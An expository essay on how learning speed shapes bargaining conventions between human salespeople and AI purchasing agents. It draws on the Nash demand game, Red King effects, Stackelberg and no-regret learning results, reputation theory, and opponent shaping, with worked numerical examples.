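# Adaptation speed and bargaining conventions between people and AI agents

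## The bargaining game, conventions and learning speed

When two groups bargain repeatedly, they can settle into a convention about who gets how much. Biologists, philosophers and economists have modeled how such conventions form, and in many of their models the speed at which each group learns affects which convention the groups reach. The question is now a practical one too, because companies have begun to let AI agents bargain for them. PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) that agents were already negotiating supplier contracts in July 2026. Walmart uses a negotiating agent from Pactum. According to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), Pactum claims on its website that Walmart has used its bots to get more time to pay thousands of suppliers.

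Suppose buyers' AI agents and human salespeople negotiate the same kind of order every week. Each order is worth 10 more to the buyer than it costs the supplier to fill, and the price determines how the two sides split that surplus. At first their demands vary, and some orders fall through because the two sides together ask for more than 10. After several hundred orders, most salespeople have learned that an agent will hold out for 6, so they ask for 4, and the agents keep asking for 6 because salespeople accept 4. New salespeople learn from colleagues to expect 4. Nobody decided on this split, and orders would have gone through just as well with an even one.

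The salespeople and the agents now have a convention, which is a pattern of behaviour that each side keeps to because the other side does, although another pattern would also have worked. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, describes such a pattern as "customary, expected and self-enforcing". He formally defines it as an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction that has more than one equilibrium. An equilibrium is a combination of actions from which nobody gains by departing alone. Driving on the right, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), is a convention because everyone could drive on the left instead. Sleeping is not a convention, even though everyone does it, because there is no alternative to it. People can form a convention without making an agreement, as in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into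 the same stroke without promising each other anything.

The rowers hardly care which rhythm they settle on, but the buyer and the supplier dividing a surplus care a good deal about who gets the 6. Both would still rather have either split than no deal. O’Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, points out that a difference in learning speed can favour one side only in situations like this, where several equilibria exist and the two sides disagree about which is best.

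### The Nash demand game

The standard model of such a situation is the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash. Two players each demand a share of a resource. If the demands add up to no more than the resource, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get little or nothing. Researchers often simplify the game to three demands, Low, Medium and High. If the resource is 10, the demands are 4, 5 and 6, and both players get nothing when bargaining fails, the payoffs are as follows (the buyer's comes first in each cell).

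| | Supplier demands 4 | Supplier demands 5 | Supplier demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Buyer demands 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Three cells are stable. At 5–5, a player who raises their demand to 6 gets nothing, and one who lowers it to 4 loses 1. At 6–4, the buyer already has the most the game allows, and a supplier who asks for 5 or 6 pushes the total over 10 and gets nothing. The same reasoning holds at 4–6 with the roles exchanged. In every other cell, at least one player would gain by changing their demand. At 4–4, 2 units are unclaimed, and either player could get them by asking for 6. At 6–6, both players get nothing, and either would do better by asking for 4.

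This stability depends on the players' disagreement points, which are what they get if they fail to agree. LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, note that all three equilibria exist only if both disagreement points lie below the Low demand. A supplier who could sell the same goods elsewhere for a gain of 4.5 would have no reason to accept 4, so the convention that gives the buyer 6 would no longer be stable.

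All three stable splits use up the whole 10. The payoffs alone do not determine which split two groups will reach. It also depends on where the groups start and how they learn.

### How a group comes to treat outsiders differently

In a single group whose members cannot tell one another apart, 5–5 is the only one of the three splits that can become a convention. If everybody demands 6, every deal fails, and if everybody demands 4, anyone who asks for more does better. A 6–4 split needs some sign by which the two players know who takes which share.

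In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated populations whose players could demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a resource. When players had no visible tags, a population could reach a state where everyone demanded 50, or it could fall into what the paper calls a fractious state, where some players demand 70 and others 30. In the fractious state, many meetings fail or leave part of the resource unclaimed, and the average player gets about a quarter of the resource instead of half. In other simulations, each player had a dark or light tag that had no bearing on skill, memory or payoffs, and players kept separate records of how dark and light opponents had behaved. In one run with 50 players of each type, a class system appeared after 225 periods. Players split evenly with their own type, but when dark and light players met, the dark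 player took 70 and the light player settled for 30. The dark type gained this advantage only through chance in early play.

In this kind of model, a strategy is a pair of demands, one for members of the player's own group and one for outsiders. O'Connor writes ⟨Med, High⟩ for a player who demands 5 within the group and 6 outside it. A class convention needs both demands, because members who demanded the same amount from everyone could not split evenly with each other and also take more from outsiders. One demand is enough when members of a group never bargain with each other, as in biological models of two species that trade services.

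Applying this to AI agents is an inference that requires two conditions. First, people must be able to recognise AI agents, or the roles must separate the two groups, as when agents always buy and people always sell. Second, people must generalise from one agent to others. LaCroix and O'Connor cite evidence that people generalise in this way over gender, race and age, so it is plausible, but not established, that they would do the same over AI agents. A salesperson who deals with the same buyer's agent every week might learn only about that agent. The two firms would then develop a habit that gives the salesperson little guidance on what to ask of other agents.

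### Two rules for learning

To say that one group learns faster than another, a model needs a rule for how behaviour changes. Two rules recur in this literature.

Under replicator dynamics, strategies that earn more than their group's average spread in proportion to the difference. Biologists use the rule for natural selection. In a human group it can stand for imitation, on the assumption that people copy whoever is doing well among their own kind. Take the buyers, and let *x*ᵢ be the share of them who make demand *i*, *u*ᵢ what that demand earns on average against the suppliers' current mix of demands, and *ū* the average earnings of all buyers. Then

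rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *r* · *x*ᵢ · (*u*ᵢ − *ū*)

The suppliers follow the same rule with their own shares and their own rate multiplier, *r*. If *r* is 3 for the buyers and 1 for the suppliers, the buyers adapt three times as fast.

In a set of lecture slides, O'Connor (2025) works out the payoffs for one such mix, in which 20 per cent of opponents demand 4, 50 per cent demand 5 and 30 per cent demand 6. A demand of 4 always succeeds and earns 4. A demand of 5 succeeds against 70 per cent of opponents and earns 3.5 on average. A demand of 6 succeeds only against the 20 per cent who demand 4, and earns 1.2 on average. If the buyers face this mix and are evenly divided among the three demands, they earn 2.9 on average, so demands of 4 and 5 spread, with 4 spreading faster, and demands of 6 become rarer. A multiplier of 3 would not change the direction of these shifts. It would change how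 far the buyers have moved by the time the suppliers' mix has shifted, which is the only way speed can affect the outcome under this rule.

The other rule is best response to a limited memory, and it involves no imitation. A best response is the action that pays most given what one expects the other side to do. Each player remembers the demands of the last *m* opponents from the other group, treats them as a fair sample of that group, and makes the demand that would have earned most against them:

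choose the demand *d* that maximises (1/*m*) · [π(*d*, *s*₁) + π(*d*, *s*₂) + … + π(*d*, *s*ₘ)]

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are the remembered demands, and π(*d*, *s*) is the payoff from demanding *d* against *s*. Suppose a supplier remembers the demands of the last ten agents it met. If nine asked for 5 and one asked for 6, a demand of 5 would have earned 4.5 on average, which beats the certain 4 from demanding 4. If three asked for 6, only two more than before, a demand of 5 would have earned 3.5, so the supplier would demand 4 instead. Axtell and his co-authors add a small probability that a player picks a demand at random, which represents mistakes and experiments.

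The memory rule has no multiplier. Under this rule, a group adapts faster when its members meet the other group more often, because new encounters displace old ones sooner, or when its members have shorter memories, because each encounter carries more weight. "Learning speed" therefore means somewhat different things under the two rules, and the models don't establish whether either rule describes how a purchasing agent's behaviour changes.

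### Starting points and basins of attraction

A convention's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends at that convention. If the demand of 5 is left out, so that everybody asks for either 4 or 6, every possible state of the two groups can be shown as a point in a square. The point's distance from the left edge is the share of buyers who demand 6, and its height is the share of suppliers who do. In the bottom right corner, all buyers demand 6 and all suppliers demand 4, which is a convention that favours buyers. The top left corner is the convention that favours suppliers. In the bottom left corner, everybody demands 4 and leaves 2 units unclaimed, and in the top right, everybody demands 6 and no deal succeeds.

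A demand of 6 earns more than a demand of 4 as long as fewer than a third of the other side also demand 6. The two demands therefore earn the same at a balance point a third of the way across the square and a third of the way up. This point is unstable, and almost any small disturbance sends the groups towards one of the two conventions. When both groups follow replicator dynamics at the same speed, the border between the basins is the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. If a larger share of buyers than suppliers demand 6 at the start, the process ends with buyers demanding 6 and suppliers demanding 4, and the reverse happens if a smaller share do. Each basin fills half the square, so the two conventions are equally likely if every starting point is equally likely.

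If the buyers adapt three times as fast, the state of the two groups moves further sideways for each step up or down, so the border bends and the basins are no longer equal. O'Connor plots a very similar game at equal speeds and again with one side three times as fast, and in the second plot the convention that favours the faster side has the smaller basin. With other payoffs, the border bends the other way. The border must still pass through the balance point, which limits how far a difference in speed can shift the odds under replicator dynamics. The basin sizes give the odds only for groups that start at random, whereas salespeople already used to giving way start in a particular part of the square.

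### The Red Queen and the Red King

Both names for the effect of speed come from biology. The older one refers to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. The biologist Leigh Van Valen named a hypothesis after the Queen. *Should we hail the Red King?*, a study of lichen genomes, recounts that he first proposed it to explain patterns of extinction in the fossil record and later stressed the role of competition between species. Biologists came to associate the Red Queen with arms races, such as the one between predator and prey, in which a species that adapts too slowly loses.

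Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann found in *The Red King Effect* (2003) that in mutualisms, relationships from which both species benefit, the slower-evolving species is likely to gain the larger share. They coined the effect's name, which the University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship, slowest-evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) explains with a chessboard. The king and queen stand at opposite ends and must agree where to meet. The king can move only one square at a time and the queen can cross the whole board, so she gives in and comes to his side.

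In bargaining models, a Red King effect means that the side that adapts more slowly is more likely to end with the larger share, and a Red Queen effect means that the faster side is. This use of "Red Queen" differs somewhat from Van Valen's, which concerned species competing for survival with no surplus to divide. Bruner, in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, extended the Red King effect from species to social groups, where the smaller group can learn faster.

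If a group of AI agents adapts much faster than the group of people it bargains with, these ideas lead to three competing views. The first is that the faster learner concedes, because it adjusts to the slower side's demands before the slower side has adjusted to its own. The second is that the faster learner dominates, because it can find and exploit patterns in the slower side's behaviour before that behaviour changes. The third is that the terms depend on factors other than speed, such as what each side can fall back on if the talks fail.

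## The view that the faster learner concedes

Suppose the buyers' AI agents and the salespeople both start by asking for too much, so that many orders fall through. The side that learns faster will lower its demands first. Once it has lowered them far enough, the other side's high demands succeed again, and that side has no reason to lower them. The AI agents, as the faster side, would end up with the smaller share, the reverse of the opening example.

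### The two-species model

The argument comes from Bergstrom and Lachmann, who asked how two species in a mutualism come to divide its benefits. The University of Washington gives the example of ants that protect the caterpillars of lycaenid butterflies from parasites. In return, the caterpillars spend much of their energy producing food rich in sugar and protein for the ants. Both species gain, but they have opposite interests in how much food the caterpillars provide.

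In the model, each individual is either generous or selfish and meets a random member of the other species. Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, restate the game with a benefit of 2 for each partner and a total cost of 1. A lone generous partner bears the full cost, two generous partners split it, and two selfish partners produce no benefit. Each cell shows the payoff to the individual named on the left.

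| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Selfish** | 2 | 0 |

Being selfish works better with a generous partner and being generous works better with a selfish one, so the game has two stable outcomes. In each, one species is entirely selfish and the other entirely generous. Each species does better in the outcome where it is the selfish one.

Both species follow replicator dynamics, each with its own rate multiplier. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) point out that the populations in this model are infinite and have no mutations, so the starting mix determines the outcome, and evolution stops once the species reach it. With equal multipliers, the two outcomes have basins of attraction of the same size. When Gokhale and Traulsen make one species eight times slower than the other, the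 basin of the outcome that the slower species prefers grows substantially and covers most starting points.

The result carries over exactly to the bargaining game with demands of 4 and 6. Let *q* be the share of the other side that is selfish or, in the bargaining game, demands 6. The advantage of the greedier strategy over the milder one is then

between the two species: 2(1 − *q*) − [1.5(1 − *q*) + *q*] = 0.5 − 1.5*q*

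in the bargaining game: 6(1 − *q*) − 4 = 2 − 6*q*

The second expression is always four times the first. Replicator dynamics depend only on these differences, so the two games follow the same paths and have the same basins of attraction, but the bargaining game runs four times as fast. The claim that salespeople and purchasing agents change their demands by this rule is still an inference.

### A worked example with demands of 4 and 6

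The numbers in this example come from arithmetic on the payoffs, not from a published study. Half of the AI agents and half of the people demand 6, and the rest demand 4. The AI agents learn three times as fast as the people.

Against this mix, a demand of 4 yields 4 and a demand of 6 yields 3 on average, so both groups lower their demands, the AI group three times as fast. The table shows how the two groups' demands change from there.

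| AI agents demanding 6 | People demanding 6 | Average payoff to an AI agent from demanding 6 | Average payoff to a person from demanding 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 47% | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 33% | 47% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 50% | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 56% | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 73% | 1.6 | 5.9 |

When the share of AI agents demanding 6 has fallen to a third, 47 per cent of the people still demand 6. As the agents' share falls further, demanding 6 earns people more than demanding 4, so more of them begin to demand 6 again. Nearly half of the people already demand 6, so the agents still do better by demanding 4 and keep switching to it. In the end, every agent demands 4 and every person demands 6.

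If the two groups had learned at the same speed, they would have lowered their demands towards the balance point at the same rate, and neither would have gained an advantage. The difference in speed can give people the advantage even from a slightly weaker start. If half of the agents demand 6 at the outset, people get the larger share as long as more than about 43 per cent of people also start by demanding 6.

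The example leaves out the demand of 5. This omission makes no difference while nobody demands 5, because doing so earns less than demanding 6 against opponents who ask only for 4 or 6. But if some people and some agents had started by demanding 5, the two groups might have settled on the even split.

### How large the advantage is

Adapting first hurts the faster side here because both sides start with too many high demands. If both groups started below the balance point of one-third, both would begin making more high demands. The faster group would pass one-third first, and the slower group would then start making fewer. Gokhale and Traulsen explain the slower side's overall advantage by comparing how many starting points fall into each case. In the 4–6 game, both groups start above a third in four-ninths of the square of starting points, and both start below a third in only one-ninth.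 In the remaining four-ninths, one group starts above a third and the other below, and the higher group gets the larger share whatever the speeds. Other payoffs, or encounters among more than two individuals, move the balance point and can reverse the effect.

Solving the replicator equations numerically gives the size of the advantage, though these figures are again arithmetic and not published findings. When AI agents learn three times as fast as people, the basin of the convention that favours people covers about 56 per cent of the square. At eight times the speed, the ratio that Gokhale and Traulsen plot, it covers about 60 per cent. It can never exceed two-thirds, because even an infinitely fast group wins wherever the slower group starts below a third. Under this model, if every starting point is equally likely, a difference in speed can therefore improve people's odds from even to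 at most two to one.

Bergstrom told the University of Washington that the finding was one building block in evolutionary theory, and that learning how important it is for real mutualisms would take much more refinement and examination. He also did not expect natural selection to favour species that evolve slowly.

Bergstrom and Lachmann found that the slower species' advantage is larger when the population is structured, meaning that individuals meet some partners more often than others. One plausible reason is that a selfish individual then gains more from its own firmness. In a fully mixed population, it pushes the whole other species very slightly towards generosity and gains little itself. If it keeps the same partners and they adapt to it in particular, they soon become generous towards it.

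Damore and Gore, in *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions*, studied a model of local adaptation in which a host lives with symbionts that can adapt to it. When the symbionts evolve much faster than the host, the equilibrium is the same as if the host had moved first and the symbionts had responded. Moving first helps the host in a mutualism but puts it at a disadvantage in an antagonistic relationship.

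Many commercial relationships have a similar structure. A salesperson who deals with the same buyer's agent every week and refuses to go below 6 gives that agent a run of failed orders to learn from. If the agent adapts quickly and separately to each counterpart, the salesperson could get 6 even if other people don't change how they bargain. This is an inference from models of hosts and symbionts, and it assumes that the buyer's agent cannot order from another supplier.

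### Slowness as commitment

In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann describe the advantage of slow evolution as a form of commitment. They write that it "effectively ties the hands of a species" over evolutionary time, which allows the species to commit to threats and so bargain more effectively.

The idea of commitment comes from the study of human conflict. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other can avoid a crash only by swerving. The payoffs in Bergstrom and Lachmann's game have the same order as those in chicken, where the best result for a driver is to go straight while the other swerves, followed by both swerving,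 swerving alone, and crashing.

Bergstrom's account of the ants shows how slowness could serve the same purpose as the missing steering wheel. Whenever some ants evolve to leave in search of a better deal, the caterpillars face pressure to offer more food. If the ants stay, they eventually evolve to accept less. A species' rate of evolution therefore determines how long it can keep taking a poor offer before adapting to it.

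The comparison with chicken is imperfect, however. The driver chooses to throw away the wheel, whereas a slow learner hasn't chosen to be slow and may not know that it is. The driver's move also works only if the other driver sees it and understands what it means. In the two-species model, the fast side gives way because its high demands keep failing, whether or not it understands why.

This makes slowness more robust than deliberate commitment in one respect, since it requires no announcement that the other side could fail to hear or refuse to believe. But it is also less useful, because a driver who plans to commit can choose what to commit to, while a slow group stays close to whatever it was already doing. If most salespeople are used to asking for 4, their slowness keeps them there. To get more, they would have to raise their demands first and then stop adjusting, and a group unaware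 of its advantage has no reason to do that.

Slow learning also only partly commits people to a high demand. In the worked example, people begin to lower their demands, then return to higher ones because the AI agents lower theirs faster. Holding out is also worse for the individual at first. While half of the agents demand 6, a salesperson who switches from 6 to 4 raises their own average from 3 to 4. The group gains its advantage only if enough members are slow to make a change that would benefit each of them at the time.

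### Leaders, followers and update frequency

Machine learning research has reached a closely related idea through leader–follower games, also called Stackelberg games, in which the leader fixes its behaviour first and the follower then chooses its best response. If the leader in the bargaining game fixes a demand of 6, the follower must choose between 4 and nothing, so it takes 4 and the leader gets 6.

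Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that when an algorithm and the people it makes decisions about both learn gradually, how often each updates relative to the other decides which one leads. People can change their behaviour to get better results from the algorithm. For example, if a bank uses credit scores to decide on loans, applicants might sign up for many credit cards to raise their scores. Earlier work had treated the organisation that runs the algorithm as the leader and had assumed that people respond to it instantly.

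Their example of a spam filter makes the reasoning easier to follow. Let θ be the filter, μ the kind of email that spammers send, and *R*(μ, θ) the spammers' loss, which is high when few people click on their emails. If the filter stays in place for months, the spammers can treat it as fixed and do best to

choose μ to minimise *R*(μ, θ)

Now suppose that the operator retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week. Almost all of a new batch of emails will meet a filter that has already adjusted to it. If θ*ᵣ*(μ) is the filter that results from emails of type μ, the spammers do best to

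choose μ to minimise *R*(μ, θ*ᵣ*(μ))

In the second case, the spammers are the leaders, because they choose emails based on how they expect the filter to change in response. The operator has become the follower by updating faster, because a much faster player has time to reach its best response between any two moves of the slower one.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that the results approach those of a Stackelberg game with the slower side as leader when the gap in update frequencies is large and the slower side uses no-regret learning. Under no-regret learning, a player's average loss comes to match what it would have been under the best single choice in hindsight. When people are the slower side, this comparison must account for how the algorithm would have reacted to each choice. They must learn which of their own actions bring about a favourable reaction, but they don't need to know how the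 algorithm works. Bergstrom and Lachmann's slow species doesn't need to learn this, because it responds only to the other species' current mix of strategies.

People do sometimes lead fast algorithms in this way. Zrnic and colleagues cite observations of ride-hailing drivers who coordinated to log off in large numbers. The platform's pricing algorithm reacted to the apparent shortage by raising fares, and the drivers then logged back in. Because the algorithm reacted quickly, the drivers could predict and trigger its response. This is one of the clearer real cases of slower people gaining from a faster machine's responsiveness. However, the drivers had to coordinate, and they earned higher fares for a while without establishing a lasting convention about how to divide them.

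In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, following is never worse than leading. Veller and colleagues give a simple example in which one player gets 1 by matching the other's choice and the other gets 1 by avoiding a match. Whoever chooses first gets nothing, because the opponent can see the choice and respond to it. The faster-learner-concedes view therefore applies where both sides want a deal and commitment has value, and it gives no reason to expect slowness to help in a zero-sum game.

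Zrnic and colleagues also found cases where both sides prefer the same order of play. In one, the organisation fits a linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of measured features. People can shift their features by up to a fixed budget to raise their predicted outcome. With a budget of 2 and true weights whose overall length is 1, the paper's formulas give these results.

| | People lead | Organisation leads |
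|---|---|---|
| Average increase in people's predicted outcome | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Organisation's additional loss from manipulation | 0.25 | 0.4 |

When the organisation leads, its model stays in place long enough for people to use their whole budget against it, so the organisation gives the features less weight in anticipation. When people lead, they use only half of the budget, because using more would make the fast-moving model discount their features too heavily. Both sides do better as a result. In simulations of a related classification model, the slower side made 50,000 moves, and the faster side made 100 or 200 updates after each one. Both sides again generally did at least as well when people led as when the organisation led.

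For bargaining, the study supports the view that a faster side can end up as the follower. Whether following is a loss depends on the game, and in the 4–6 game it is. Unlike Bergstrom and Lachmann's species, the organisation can choose its speed, because Zrnic and colleagues assume that it can estimate how quickly people adapt and set its own update frequency above or below theirs. On this model, a company whose purchasing agents lost out by adapting quickly could take the lead by updating them less often than the salespeople adapt.

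### Why the fast side must respond only to present payoffs

In both models, the faster side treats the other side's current behaviour as fixed. The fast species adapts to the current mix of generous and selfish partners, and the operator of a fast filter fits it to the emails arriving now. Neither adjusts for how its own response will affect what the other side does next. The view that the faster learner concedes depends on this assumption.

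An AI agent in the worked example gains 1 per order by switching its demand from 6 to 4, because at that moment demanding 4 earns it 4 and demanding 6 earns it 3. If all the agents switch, they settle into a convention that pays them 4 on every later order, when the other convention would have paid them 6. An agent that learns only from the results of its latest orders cannot take this future loss of 2 per order into account. A system that its developer retrains every night to maximise the surplus from the previous day's deals would fit this description fairly well, but one trained to maximise earnings over a long series of deals with the same people might not.

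Looking ahead may not keep agents from conceding if they act separately. In a large market, an agent that keeps demanding 6 bears all the losses from its own failed orders, while every agent benefits if people learn from it to ask for 4. Each agent could therefore understand the situation and still switch to 4.

A company that runs thousands of purchasing agents under a single policy can instead keep all of them at 6. It earns less than 4 per order for as long as more than a third of the salespeople also ask for 6. But salespeople who meet only demands of 6 earn nothing unless they ask for 4, so they too will lower their demands, however slowly. Once they do, the company collects 6 on each order. Whether that justifies the early losses depends on how long the salespeople take to adjust.

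## The view that the faster learner dominates

A company that keeps all its purchasing agents asking for 6 until salespeople learn to ask for 4 is acting as the leader, even though it could adjust faster than they can. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect AI systems that adapt while in use to have competitive advantages over systems that don't and over systems with humans in the loop. This general prediction doesn't settle who gets the larger share of a bargain.

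### The cost of holding at 6

Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that half of the people demand 6 and half demand 4, but every AI agent demands 6 from now on. People learn by replicator dynamics. Demanding 6 earns them nothing and demanding 4 earns them 4, so the odds that a salesperson demands 6 fall by the same percentage every week. The table assumes a fall of 10 per cent a week and one order per salesperson per week, and compares the company's earnings with the 4 per order it could have earned by conceding. These figures are again arithmetic, not published findings.

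| Week | People demanding 6 | Company's average payoff per order | Running total compared with taking 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 42% | 3.5 | −3.1 |
| 7 | 35% | 3.9 | −3.7 |
| 10 | 28% | 4.3 | −3.2 |
| 15 | 19% | 4.9 | +0.2 |
| 26 | 7% | 5.6 | +14.8 |
| 52 | under 1% | 6.0 | +63.3 |

The company earns less than 4 per order for seven weeks and loses a total of 3.7 per salesperson, slightly less than one order would have paid. It recovers the loss by week 15. After a year it is 63 ahead and gains almost 2 more on each further order.

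This calculation doesn't include the AI agents' learning speed. The cost depends on how fast people learn, and it is higher when they learn slowly. If the odds fell by only 1 per cent a week, the company's deficit would reach about 34, and it would take about 145 weeks to break even.

Holding firm can even overturn a convention that favours people. Suppose that salespeople follow the memory rule, and each remembers ten demands, all for 4. The company then starts demanding 6. After four failed orders, a demand of 6 would have earned the salesperson an average of 3.6 against the remembered demands, so the salesperson asks for 4 from then on. The company has lost 16 and gains 2 on each later order, so it breaks even on the twelfth order. If salespeople remember 100 demands, 34 orders fail and the company breaks even on the 102nd.

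If the two sides have been splitting evenly and salespeople remember ten demands, three failed orders are enough to change a salesperson's mind. Those three orders cost the company 15, and it then gains only 1 per order over the even split, so it doesn't break even until the eighteenth order.

### Reputation with a patient player

Economists studied this trade-off long before today's AI agents. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, analysed a game in which one long-run player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but sees everything that happened before. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the long-run player will always take the action it would most like to commit to. Fudenberg and Levine proved that the long-run player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium then exceeds a bound, which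 approaches the payoff from commitment as the player becomes more patient.

Manea gives a formula for the payoff from commitment in *Reputation*, a set of MIT lecture notes:

*u*\* = max over *a*₁ of [ min over *a*₂ in BR(*a*₁) of *u*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂) ]

Here *a*₁ is the long-run player's action, BR(*a*₁) is the set of the opponent's best responses to it, and *u*₁ is the long-run player's payoff. In the bargaining game, an AI agent that commits to a demand earns that demand when the salesperson best-responds, so its best commitment is 6.

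Opponents can't hold out for long against an agent that keeps demanding 6. A salesperson asks for more than 4 only if they think the chance that the agent will demand 6 is at most one in three. If the agent then demands 6, the order fails, and by Bayes' rule the probability that the agent always demands 6 at least triples. If salespeople start by putting that probability at 1 per cent, it is at least 81 per cent after four failed orders, and every later salesperson asks for 4. Even if they start at one in a million, no more than 12 orders can fail.

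Patience matters because the failed orders come first. If four orders fail and all later ones pay 6, holding firm beats accepting 4 on every order only if the company values each order at more than about 90 per cent of the one before it.

The theorem concerns patience rather than speed of learning. It also requires a short-sighted opponent, which Manea notes could be a single, very impatient player. Some salespeople may be like this, but one who expects hundreds more orders from the same buyer could hold at 6 to build a reputation of their own. Salespeople at different firms also rarely see one another's negotiations, so the company might have to prove its firmness to each supplier separately and bear the cost each time.

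### What an optimiser can secure against a no-regret learner

People don't need to reason about an agent's character for its firmness to work. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied a repeated game of *T* rounds between a no-regret learner and an optimiser, who knows that the learner follows such a rule and plans accordingly. The learner's regret is how much more the best single action in hindsight would have earned in total, and under a no-regret rule the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the optimiser can secure a total of at least

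(*V* − ε)*T* − *o*(*T*)

*V* is the Stackelberg value, the amount a leader earns per round when the follower best-responds. ε can be any positive number, and *o*(*T*) is a loss that becomes negligible per round in a long enough game.

The proof is simple in the 4–6 game. If the agent always demands 6, a salesperson loses 4 each time they ask for 6 instead of 4. After *n* such failures, their regret is 4*n*. Their average regret can shrink to zero only if the share of orders that fail also shrinks to zero, so the agent's average payoff approaches 6. This may take many orders. For example, if a salesperson's regret over *T* orders can be as high as 6√*T*, 15 of the first 100 orders may fail, and the agent would average 5.1. Over 10,000 orders, at most 150 would fail, and the agent would average at least 5.9.

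In some games, the optimiser can do better than *V*. Many common learning rules are mean-based, meaning they favour whichever action has the best cumulative record. An optimiser can build up a good record for one of the learner's actions, then change its own behaviour and profit while the learner is slow to abandon that action. Deng and colleagues show that this can't yield a lasting gain in constant-sum games or when the learner has only two actions. It also fails against learners with no swap regret, which couldn't have done noticeably better by replacing one of their actions with another wherever they used it. In the 4–6 game, the optimiser can't gain any more because *V* is already the highest payoff.

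Negotiating price, delivery and payment dates together might leave more room for such tactics, but good plans can be hard to compute. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's payoff in every general-sum game, even if the optimiser knows the learner's rule exactly. This is a worst-case result, though, and a company can hold at 6 without an elaborate plan.

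Facing several learners at once can weaken the optimiser's position. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimiser earns strictly less than the Stackelberg value. Salespeople in separate negotiations are closer to the one-learner case, but suppliers who compete for the same order affect one another's payoffs, so the one-learner guarantee may not apply to them.

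### Steering the other side's learning

An agent can influence how its opponent learns without holding one demand forever. In machine learning, opponent shaping means choosing one's behaviour to steer the opponent's learning. An early and influential method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters that determine the two agents' behaviour, and *V*¹ and *V*² their expected long-run payoffs. A naive learner changes θ¹ in the direction that would raise *V*¹ if the other agent stayed as it is. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise *V*¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its payoff after the other agent has taken one naive learning step, Δθ² = η∇₂*V*². Its update is

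θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁*V*¹ + δη(∇₂*V*¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*²

The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ¹ and θ². The term δ∇₁*V*¹ is the naive learner's update, with step size δ. In the last term, ∇₂*V*¹ measures how a change in the other agent's behaviour would affect the LOLA agent's payoff, and ∇₁∇₂*V*² measures how a change in the LOLA agent's behaviour would change the other agent's next step. Together they move the LOLA agent towards behaviour that leads the other agent to learn in ways that raise the LOLA agent's payoff. The factor η is the other agent's learning rate, so the last term is zero if the other agent doesn't learn.

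Applying this update to the 4–6 game shows how it differs from naive learning. Let *a* be the probability that an AI agent demands 6, and *h* the probability that a person does. The AI agent changes *a* in proportion to

(2 − 6*h*) + 36η*a*

If *a* and *h* are both one-half, the naive part is −1, so a naive agent starts to concede. The steering part is 18η, so a LOLA agent becomes firmer if η is greater than 1/18. In this example, that means people must reduce their probability of demanding 6 by more than about 5.6 percentage points before the agent's next update. If people are slower than that, the LOLA agent concedes too, because it looks only one step ahead and accounts for too little of the eventual benefit. An agent that updates far more often than people learn would therefore need to look many steps ahead to avoid conceding.

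Foerster and colleagues tested learning-aware (LOLA) agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player received −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so the naive learner did worse than its opponent but better than it would have against another naive learner.

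These agents could read their opponent's parameters, which a purchasing agent can't do with a salesperson. In a harder game, where agents cooperated by collecting coins of their own colour, pairs of LOLA agents with this access cooperated about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent when they had to infer each other's policy from behaviour.

Later papers found other weaknesses in LOLA. *COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA agent may assume the wrong learning rate for its opponent, and that LOLA agents expect to shape others without having to adapt when others shape them. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces some of LOLA's failures to agents that press ahead because they assume the opponent will respond. In bargaining, this would resemble a buyer who keeps demanding 6 from people who don't intend to give way.

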